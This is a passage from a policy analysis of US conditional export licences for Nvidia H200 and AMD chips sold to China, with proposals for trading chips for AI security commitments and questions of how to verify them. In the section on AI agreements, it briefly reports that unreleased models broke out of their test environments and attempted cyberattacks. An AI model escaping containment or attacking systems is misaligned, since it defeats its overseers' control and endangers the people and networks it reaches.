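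Joint inspection has a close precedent, with a Chinese company as the supplier rather than the buyer. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where British staff supervised by the intelligence agency GCHQ examined its telecoms equipment for flaws and back doors. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because staff had trouble confirming that the code they examined was the code running in British networks. A year later Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks, after American sanctions had put the company's chip supply in doubt. Inspection gave Britain a much better understanding of the equipment, but it couldn't settle whether to use it, which depended largely on trust in the Chinese government.

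The monitor could also be placed outside the chip. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes separate devices, attached to the chips or their network cables, among its six layers of verification. Such a device could use older, simpler components that both countries can make and examine. Britain and Norway tried something similar from 2007, jointly building equipment to confirm facts about a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or seriously tested.

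The remaining proposal is a neutral verifier, perhaps an international agency or an organisation in a third country. It could hold the customer records, inspect the building and tell BIS only whether the conditions were being met. That would protect Chinese companies' secrets better than an American inspector would. The private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald favour would need accreditation from BIS, so Beijing is unlikely to regard them as neutral.

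The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is the usual model. It failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, when it relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities. A chip inspectorate that visited only registered data centres could miss smuggled chips in the same way.

Argentina and Brazil offer a more encouraging example. Since 1991 they have run a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. This reciprocity made it easier for each government to accept inspection. Under a chip licence, only the Chinese buyer would be inspected, and using a neutral verifier would not remove that imbalance.

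## The H200 licences of 2026 as a test of conditional licensing

BIS's rule of 15 January 2026 is the fullest trial so far of conditional licensing for AI chips sold to China. Nvidia and AMD had regained access to the Chinese market for their slower chips in 2025 by agreeing to share revenue, and BIS never enforced the security duties in the AI Diffusion Rule. For the H200, BIS set terms on quantity, users and testing, and by mid-May it had approved almost 880,000 chips under them. Few of those chips are known to have reached a Chinese data centre, mostly because Beijing kept them out. The case is therefore much better evidence of how the US government grants conditional licences than of whether buyers keep to the conditions.

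### The terms of the January rule

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) introduced the rule as the follow-up to that announcement.

The rule covers chips with a TPP (BIS's measure of speed) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well inside both limits and AMD's MI325X only just fits, which suggests that BIS set the limits to fit products it had already decided to allow. BIS's summary of the rule adds that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The binding text omits this condition, but it bases export limits on past US sales, so a chip designed only for China, as Nvidia's H20 was, would have a limit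 of zero.

Several terms protect American customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security compares the two in total TPP, which for a single product is the same as counting chips. It counts American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application. If American customers had received two million H200s since 2024, Nvidia could send a million to China, and the cap would allow it to send them all in one year.

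The terms also prohibit military, military-intelligence and weapons uses of the chips. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not buy the chips or use them remotely. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries, and describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

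A buyer that rents out computing power also needs permission from BIS to share the weights of a model trained on the chips with any user not named in the application. It may not give military or listed users remote access to such a model. Read literally, these restrictions are severe. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes many of its Qwen models for anyone to download, including the Chinese navy. To comply, it would have to train its open models on other chips or ask BIS for permission to publish them. A chatbot hosted on Alibaba's own servers could also breach the rule, because a soldier can open an account. The rule includes no guidance on how a company with millions of anonymous users could prevent this.

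Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip. It measures speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links to other chips, and confirms that none exceeds the figures in the application. It must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there, and it may earn nothing from the sale except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters who use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

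### How the government collects its 25%

Trump wrote on social media that 25% would go to the United States, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. The government collects this share as an import duty, although the chips are destined for China.

A shipment straight from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to Shanghai would still face a presumption of denial. ArentFox Schiff's legal note *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the exporter must first bring foreign-made chips into the United States and pay the 25% duty, and can then export them under a licence. The laboratory tests must also take place in the United States, so a seller can't avoid this route.

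On a chip valued at $30,000, the duty would be $7,500. Every licensed chip also passes through American customs twice, which could help with verification because the government can count exports without relying on the seller's figures.

### What BIS can check and what it takes on trust

Most of the evidence in an application comes from the two companies that want the sale to go through:

| Condition | Evidence in the application | What BIS could compare it with |
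|---|---|---|
| Speed, memory and links of the chip | Exporter's specifications | The laboratory's tests |
| No more than half of American shipments | Exporter's shipping data | Customs records |
| No delay for American buyers | Exporter's certification and supporting data | Complaints from American buyers |
| No military or listed users | Exporter's confirmation | The Entity List, Chinese purchase records, intelligence |
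| Screening of the buyer's customers | Buyer's description, sent by the exporter | A visit or an audit |
| Names of remote users | Buyer's list, sent by the exporter | The buyer's billing records |
| No passing on of trained models | Exporter's statement, based on the buyer's word | Very little |
| Physical security of the site | Exporter's description | A visit |

The laboratory verifies what the chip is, and customs records could verify the quantity. The other terms rest more on signed statements. The penalties for false statements give Nvidia a strong reason to be careful about its own. But Nvidia mostly knows about remote users and trained models from what the buyer has told it, and the rule allows it to verify those points "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which means through the same buyer.

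BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, using "any methods it deems appropriate", which could mean site visits, intelligence reports or a phone call. The rule doesn't require visits after delivery, location checks or regular reports from the buyer. BIS or its supporters have proposed or used all of these elsewhere. BIS can add such terms to an individual licence, but the published figures don't show whether it did. An exporter can also apply before filing the certification, as long as it commits to filing it before the chips leave.

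The rule's strictest check guards against Nvidia selling a faster chip as an H200. Few people feared this, although Nvidia has often designed chips to sit just under American limits. The main fear was that the wrong people would use genuine H200s, and the rule relies on paperwork to prevent that.

### Nearly 880,000 approvals by 11 May

David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* reported that the department had not approved any sales.

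By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 chips in 21 applications, or 25.5% of the 3,444,160 requested, according to records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), released on 19 November. Nvidia accounted for 579,868 of the approved chips and AMD for 300,000. None had shipped. If Peters's February account was right, BIS approved all 879,868 chips in just eleven weeks.

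The approved chips equal about 980,000 H100s, counting each MI325X as 1.3 H100s because it is faster. That is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and over a third of China's total supply, which ChinaTalk estimated at 2.7 million. The requests exceeded ChinaTalk's estimate of the total supply.

The committee named four buyers on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military: Tencent and its subsidiaries (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000, which is higher than the committee's figure for Alibaba and lower than its figure for Tencent. James may have been describing individual licences or later approvals, but the committee's numbers are the better guide because they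 come from BIS's own records.

On 19 December 2025, before the rule existed, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Tencent's approved total was about a third of that.

The May figures are not final. On 14 July, Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that a unit of ZTE and two other Chinese companies were among the latest to receive approval for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. A conditional licence depends heavily on the buyer's assurances, and ZTE had already broken one settlement with BIS over illegal exports.

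### Beijing's limits on the same chips

Chinese customs officers told shipping agents in mid-January that H200s could not enter the country, Reuters reported. By the end of the month, Beijing had given several large technology companies conditional approval to buy them. By May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but no H200s had been delivered. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". His description covered both mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

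That month Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The Information reported that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and that Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. This fits the view that Beijing wants foreign chips only for work that Chinese chips still do badly.

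By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Beijing wanted most of the remaining licensed chips kept outside the mainland, which in practice meant Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need around 750 megawatts before cooling, about the output of a large power station.

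That many H200s were reportedly waiting there in early November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the figure to two people familiar with the matter. It described the chips as awaiting shipment to the mainland, whereas James had said most of each allowance had to stay outside it. Chips would pile up in Hong Kong whether Beijing was delaying their entry or permanently excluding them, and it may not have decided which to do.

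Because of the shortage, dealers in mainland China were offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan (about $840,000) by the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes. If Tencent quietly moved its own licensed chips from Hong Kong to its own data centre, it might break only China's import rules. If a middleman sold the chips to somebody else, that would probably break the American licence too. Beijing's import limits had roughly tripled what a middleman could earn from such a sale.

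Meanwhile ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are slower and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The H200 licence terms on users and trained models do not apply to those cards. A buyer who dislikes the terms can use weaker chips instead, but needs more of them.

### Nvidia's sales and the halt in November

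On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that in the quarter to 25 October the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

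The published figures for chips approved, stored and sold don't fit together well:

| Figure | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3,444,160 | By 11 May |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | By 11 May |
| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | Fewer than 200,000 | July |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | By early November |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November |
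| Implied by Nvidia's sales, at $25,000 to $35,000 a chip | About 70,000 to 95,000 | Quarter to 25 October |

If Nvidia's $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of any plausible price. Earlier sales can't explain the gap, because Kessler said in mid-July that very few chips had reached even Hong Kong. The stockpile might include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or chips from other sellers. The two sources may also have been wrong. The financial figure is stronger evidence, since investors could sue Nvidia for misstating it, and it fits with several companies having received about 10,000 chips each.

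Nvidia's licensed sales in that quarter therefore probably came to at most about a tenth of the chips that BIS had approved by May. The 25% duty on those sales would be about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price.

### How critics and defenders read the figures

At a House hearing the day before the rule took effect, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI but warned against giving it more advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Critics could make much more specific complaints after the records were released in November.

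In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies that the Pentagon calls military. The four companies' 272,000 chips are 31% of those approved, so his percentage is right for approvals, but the records don't show how many chips each company received.

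Approving these companies did not by itself break the rule. The Pentagon's list mainly affects its own contracts, while the rule uses the narrower definition of a military user in export law. "No military users" therefore does not mean that the government has ruled out companies it links to the army. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Bloomberg Law noted. Tencent, however, had been on the list since January 2025, and its allocation of 150,000 chips was the largest of the four. BIS may have had good grounds for disagreeing with the Pentagon about Tencent, but it has not published them.

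Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, focused on middlemen. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he called fake and suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had found empty offices and links to companies under national-security sanctions. Mast said it would be a "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to them, though he did not claim to know that it had, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

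The committee also found that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Because the rating was the same for Tencent and for a company with an empty office, it didn't help officials tell them apart. The exporters wrote the applications and wanted approval, so their self-assessments are worth little without an outside check.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny". Reporting about Kessler gives this some support. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised that report as saying he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. In response to the wider criticism, BIS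 said its decisions involve consultation among several agencies. Both accounts could be true, because an official can consult other agencies and then overrule them.

The H200 rule's ban on listed users depends on BIS keeping its export control list up to date. Meeks had complained in July that BIS had added no Chinese companies to the list since October. Reuters had reported that Commerce was holding off on listing more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A Chinese cloud company could therefore screen every customer honestly against the list and still accept one that American officials privately considered dangerous.

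Defenders point to the approval rate. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said BIS had approved about one chip in four and did not seem to be "approving everything they got willy nilly". Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" after a review of more than half a year. (The Tencent application that the committee highlighted was less than five months old when BIS drew up its May summary.)

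The approval rate is weaker evidence of scrutiny than it looks. Under the 50% cap, exporting all 3.44 million chips would have required 6.9 million earlier sales of the same products to American customers. Nvidia has said it shipped about four million Hopper chips outside China, counting all models. BIS would therefore have had to turn down a large share of the requests even if it had trusted every buyer. Applicants who expect cuts also tend to ask for more than they need, and some of the chips not approved by 11 May may have been in applications BIS had yet to decide.

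Under the cap, AMD would have to sell at least 600,000 chips to American customers to ship its 300,000 approved chips. That number looks high for a product that AMD replaced within about a year. AMD does not publish unit sales, and BIS has not released the shipping data, so outsiders can't tell whether AMD could lawfully have shipped all 300,000.

The defenders' best argument is that the terms limited the quantity, and that too few chips were delivered to change the balance. Rasgon called the shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. But Beijing was responsible for much of that. The analyst Patrick Moorhead attributed the low sales to its import limits. If China had let in everything BIS approved, its supply of compute would have grown by about a third.

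### What a small number of deliveries can show about verification

There is no public evidence that Chinese buyers have either broken or kept to the terms of their H200 licences. BIS has not published results from any visit to a site with licensed H200s. The lack of reported violations is weak evidence of compliance, because most of the chips arrived within the past few months, if they arrived at all, and BIS may not have checked for violations.

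The case provides evidence about the stages before delivery. The exporter's risk rating did not separate ordinary buyers from doubtful ones. BIS kept the applications confidential and gave Congress only a confidential list of them in July, so journalists and researchers could not check the buyers against Chinese company records until six months after the May approvals. The suspicions about Maginfra and New Matrix came from reporters visiting offices, which an agency asking for $450 million could easily afford to do.

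Supporters of conditional sales can fairly answer that these are faults in how BIS ran the scheme. Under the existing rule, BIS could have rejected unknown intermediaries, required regular reports from buyers and sent officers to each site. The number of licences was manageable. BIS had expected about 100 extra applications a year and had approved 21 by May. The 10,000 chips delivered to each large company would fill only 1,250 servers, which one inspector could count in a few days.

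It is harder to tell whether the conditions could be checked in China, because inspectors would need to enter the country. Reuters attributed Beijing's import limits to fear of dependence on American technology, so nothing suggests that the licence conditions caused the refusals. But Beijing would have to approve each American visit and tolerate the transfer of customer lists to BIS. It has shown with the H200 that it will block chips its own companies badly want, which weakens the kind of threat to withhold exports that won BIS its visits in 2022.

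Even a small delivery is enough for a useful first test. ByteDance and Tencent had their chips by late August, so if the 180-day limit on visits in China still applies, American officers have until about mid-February 2027 at the latest to visit. They could confirm that the servers are running at the locations listed in the licences and ask to see the screening records. They could not rule out that an undisclosed user has received a model trained on those servers, because neither the rule nor any existing method gives them a way to check.

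## Proposals to exchange chips for security commitments

For the H200 licences, BIS asked individual companies for promises about how they would use their chips. Several researchers have proposed a broader exchange, in which a government accepts limits on AI itself and its companies get American computing power in return. Depending on the proposal, the United States would provide new chips, old chips or rented time on chips it keeps. The proposals also differ in how much China would have to commit to, and one would require no commitment from China.

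### Chips for Peace

The best-known proposal comes from O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, an American lawyer who used to work at OpenAI. The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. States that joined would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home, testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release and monitoring the companies that use the most compute.
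- They would share the benefits, especially with poorer members, through subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.
- They would keep high-risk AI away from non-members, using export controls on chips and cloud computing and better security for model weights.

A central body would write the safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's inspectors, other members and national intelligence services would look for violations. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models. The threat is serious because, according to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

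O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join, but concedes that the scheme would be much weaker without China if China builds an independent chip industry. Such an industry would strengthen the case for admitting China, but would also make the threat of expulsion less effective.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states found to comply with an international agency's safeguards. China could qualify by complying, whatever its political system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which a chip sale to a listed country would in effect need a licence from an international authority. It also notes that it would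 be hard to stop a member from breaking the agreement later.

O'Keefe admits that the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government may go easy on a national champion, and it will find its own military's models even harder to regulate. Both the United States and China face this problem. Congress has not passed a law requiring safety tests of frontier models, so the United States would not currently meet the scheme's entry terms. O'Keefe hopes that inspections, peer reviews and intelligence combined would catch enough violations. They might, but other members would have to be willing to expel a major power.

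### Selling older chips

A simpler approach is to sell China only chips that are well behind the best American ones. This requires no commitments from the buyer that would have to be verified. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) says the Trump administration reportedly planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about America's "fourth-best" chip rested on the same idea.

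The problem with a rule that releases each chip 18 months after its launch is that it measures the lag against Nvidia's progress rather than China's. Nvidia began shipping the B200 around the end of 2024, so the rule would already let Chinese companies buy it. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H200, and even the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C.

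Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead allow only chips no better than the best that Chinese factories make in commercial quantities, and would cap sales so that the United States kept about eight or nine times as much AI compute as China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that would stop exports whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

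Any such cap requires knowing the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which Phillips-Robins and Tan put between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Suppose the target is 8 to 1 and American compute stays constant. China's total could grow by half if the true ratio is 12 to 1 (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5), but only by an eighth if it is 9 to 1. If China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, the cap would allow sales of 1.35 million in the first case and about 340,000 in the second. Epoch AI's figures imply a ratio of about 7 to 1, which is already below the target, so no sales would be allowed.

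Moolenaar suggests having the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial work, and that one bad estimate would distort a year of orders for chips that last several years. The government estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. A cap would also give Beijing a reason to hide Huawei's output, since every extra Chinese chip would reduce the number China could import.

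Limits on speed and numbers need no inspectors in China, but they do nothing to keep the chips from the Chinese military.

### Renting compute instead of selling chips

In the week that Trump announced the 15% deal on H20 sales, a CNAS commentary (2025) argued for renting American chips to Chinese companies, which would pay to use them over a network while the United States kept the chips. Another CNAS commentary (2025) the following month compared a chip to a generator. The maker of a generator cannot control what it powers once it is running, whereas an electricity company controls the supply and the price.

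Under supervised cloud access, the cloud company would know who the customer was, limit how many chips the customer could use, keep records for an auditor and suspend the account if the customer broke the terms. The remote-access rule of November 2026 could allow this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to serve Chinese companies case by case and can attach conditions.

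Renting could also satisfy some people who favour exports for commercial reasons. *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (Hiscott, 2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI: "Winning the AI race = market share." A Chinese developer who rents an Nvidia chip still uses Nvidia's software, and an American cloud company can collect the rent.

Ending a Chinese developer's rental of American chips doesn't recover a model the developer has already copied. To prevent copying, the cloud company could keep the weights in its data centre and let the developer use the finished model only over the network. The developer would then have to trust an American company with its most valuable property, and Beijing might forbid the arrangement. If the developer is allowed to copy the model, losing the rental would still harm its business, because it needs compute to serve its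 users and train its next model.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies already rent almost a quarter of their compute abroad, and many will therefore accept foreign data centres. They may not accept supervision, since until November they could usually rent without it. Rhodium Group considers closing off smuggling and unregulated remote access a prerequisite for any coherent policy, including one that channels Chinese customers to American cloud companies. Few customers would choose a supervised data centre if an unsupervised one offered the same chips.

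The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority to set the terms for remote access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments are resisting because they are wary of such broad American power over a cross-border service.

### Chips within an agreement to limit AI

The most ambitious proposal would ease the controls as part of a verified agreement in which both countries limit their AI development. Such an agreement became more plausible in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of frontier AI. They did so after unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

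In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual deal, but they accept that China must get something from it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agreement with China on AI safety without loosening chip export controls. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. It also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment ...", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* restated the plan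 and called for cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In January, Amodei had called the H200 sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

A country that is seven months ahead can slow down for a few months without losing its lead, and selling chips to its rival would use up that margin. But the plan gives China little apart from a lower risk of disaster, and China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility.

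Whether the deal needs to include chips depends on what Chinese leaders fear most. If they are as worried as Amodei about losing control of AI, they might accept limits without getting chips in return. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw a possible opening and urged both governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty from their September talks. If Chinese leaders are more afraid of American dominance, they will probably want compute as well.

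Including chips as a reward makes the promise easier to break, because a country that has agreed not to train very large models would receive the equipment for training them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers chips that run models efficiently but are poor at training them. Existing specialised chips could probably be repurposed for training, so designers would have to make future ones deliberately bad at it. Even that might not be enough, because much of today's training consists of generating answers, which these chips would do well.

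Most published proposals for such an exchange are by American or British authors. No Chinese official is known to have publicly offered limits on AI in return for chips. China condemns the controls in its Global AI Governance Initiative, and a government that considers them illegitimate has little reason to offer concessions to have them removed.

### Would China accept limits, and could anyone check them?

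Behind these proposals is a shared argument with four premises:

1. China wants American compute enough to accept limits in return.
2. Outsiders can check whether China keeps to the limits.
3. Both sides would keep the bargain.
4. The result would be safer than denying China the chips.

(Selling older chips without conditions needs only the claim about safety.)

Beijing's refusal to admit most of the licensed H200s counts against the claim that China wants chips badly enough to make security commitments in exchange. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a portfolio approach in which China tries to stay competitive while working towards self-sufficiency. A government with that strategy will take foreign chips when they are useful, but it won't give up much for them. *AI export controls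 are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

Supporters of an exchange can reply that the H200 was a poor test because it is an old chip. Beijing reportedly asked for relief on high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so offering that might get a better response. But it would also help China do without American chips. Chinese AI companies clearly want more compute, but there is much less evidence that their government would accept limits on AI to get it.

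*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on abilities that the controls themselves don't provide. Officials need to be able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted buyer from getting the same compute through the cloud or from many slower chips. Adding a security commitment to a licence doesn't create any of these abilities.

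The best reply is to ask only for promises that someone can check. Avellar and Grunewald think their methods for checking chip exports could also help monitor future international agreements on AI. Those methods would work far better for checking a limit on the size of training runs than a promise that the chips will never help the armed forces.

### How likely detection has to be

A buyer who promises to keep chips from the military may still gain by breaking the promise. If the only penalty is losing future supply, a buyer who thinks purely in these terms will keep the promise when:

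chance of detection × value of the lost supply ≥ gain from breaking the promise

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese cloud company would gain 20 by breaking its security commitment and lose 50 if it were caught and cut off from American chips. To deter it, the chance of detection must be at least 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If Chinese chips improve enough to halve the loss to 25, the chance must be at least 80%. If the loss falls below 20, the company gains by breaking the commitment even if it is sure to be caught.

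An unreliable seller weakens the company's incentive to keep its promise, just as a good substitute does. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington will withdraw the licence however well it behaves, keeping the promise protects, on average, only 25 of the original 50.

| Invented case | Value of the supply at risk | Detection needed for a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor substitutes, reliable licence | 50 | 40% |
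| Chinese chips halve the loss | 25 | 80% |
| 50% chance of withdrawal anyway | 25 | 80% |
| Both | 12.5 | No rate is high enough |

Other penalties would lower the required detection rate. If a breach also led to sanctions that cost the company another 25, the total loss in the last row would be 37.5 and the required rate would be 53%. Weak enforcement would raise the required rate. If BIS punished only half the breaches it found, the rate in the first row would rise from 40% to 80%.

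Repeating a weak check can make up for its low chance of detection. If a check every three months has a 20% chance of detecting cheating, a company that cheats all year has a 59% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8⁴), though it also gains more than it would by cheating for three months.

This calculation treats the buyer as a single decision-maker. If the navy gets the benefit and the cloud company bears the penalty, the company may want to refuse the navy but be unable to. The US government could also threaten to cut off other Chinese companies, which would give the Chinese government more to lose, but carrying out the threat would punish customers that had kept their commitments.

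### Whether China could rely on an American promise

Chinese buyers have good reason to expect sudden changes in American policy, as happened with the H20 chip in 2025. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith supported blocking the H20 but said chip policy had since become less clear. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* criticises the administration's "erratic, deal-driven approach" for making it harder for companies to plan their research and supply chains. Their Chinese customers have the same difficulty.

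Perry World House's work on Chinese military AI concludes that Beijing will keep subsidising its own chip industry whatever BIS licenses this year, because it knows Washington could restrict chips at any time. If so, a temporary loosening gives China compute without making it any more dependent on US chips, which is an argument for denying it chips.

For a bargain to last, China must believe both that the chips will keep coming if it complies and that they will stop if it doesn't. BIS has ample power to stop exports, but it has no way to bind itself, or a future Congress, to continue to allow them. When officials trade chip access for rare earths, they weaken both beliefs, because the supply then depends on something other than how buyers use the chips.

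The United States could promise a year's notice of any withdrawal not caused by a breach, and let a joint panel decide whether a breach had occurred. It could put the promise in a statute, which would take another Act of Congress to undo. It could also deliver the chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection, so that neither side risked more than one batch. But the chips would accumulate, and by the end of the deal China would have a large stock of working chips and less to lose from a cut-off.

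### Whether an exchange would be safer than denial

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues, as Nvidia does, that denying China chips speeds up the growth of its own chip industry. If so, China will eventually run advanced AI on chips that US export licences do not control. Exchanging chips for security commitments would at least secure some limits while the United States still has chips that China wants.

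The objection to these exchanges is that selling chips even to an honest buyer adds to China's compute, which helps it develop general-purpose models that its military can use. Withholding chips will also probably remain effective for the next two or three years, so an exchange would have to give the US something more valuable than the delay that withholding them causes.

A promise to exclude listed military companies probably isn't worth the chips, since it wouldn't restrict general-purpose models. A verified limit on the largest training runs might be worth them, particularly if AI is close to building its own successors. Amodei fears that it is, but he opposes offering the chips. He disagrees with Goldstein and Salib largely about whether China would sign an agreement without being offered a better position.

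### India's nuclear supplies

O'Keefe and Belfield both model their proposals on nuclear controls. India's experience is a useful comparison, since one nuclear bargain failed because of the buyer and another because of the seller.

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had secured a right to inspect. India made plutonium in the reactor and used that plutonium in a 1974 nuclear explosion, which it described as peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls.

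The United States had separately agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, with inspections. In 1978 Congress restricted nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, which India refused to do. India had broken a different promise, one that nobody could check, but Tarapur was under inspection. American shipments there still stopped within a few years, and France took over the supply.

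Chips differ from nuclear technology in important ways. A power reactor regularly needs new fuel, so its supplier keeps some control, while a chip runs for years without further deliveries. Renting out chips is closer to supplying fuel. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing it, but copying an AI model leaves no gap in any inventory. O'Keefe notes that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. China is also already the second-largest AI power, so nobody can offer it chips in return for staying out of the field.

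### First steps that either side could undo

The easiest steps don't involve chips. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The incident channel is a more useful test than the military agreement, because the next serious accident will show whether either government reports it.

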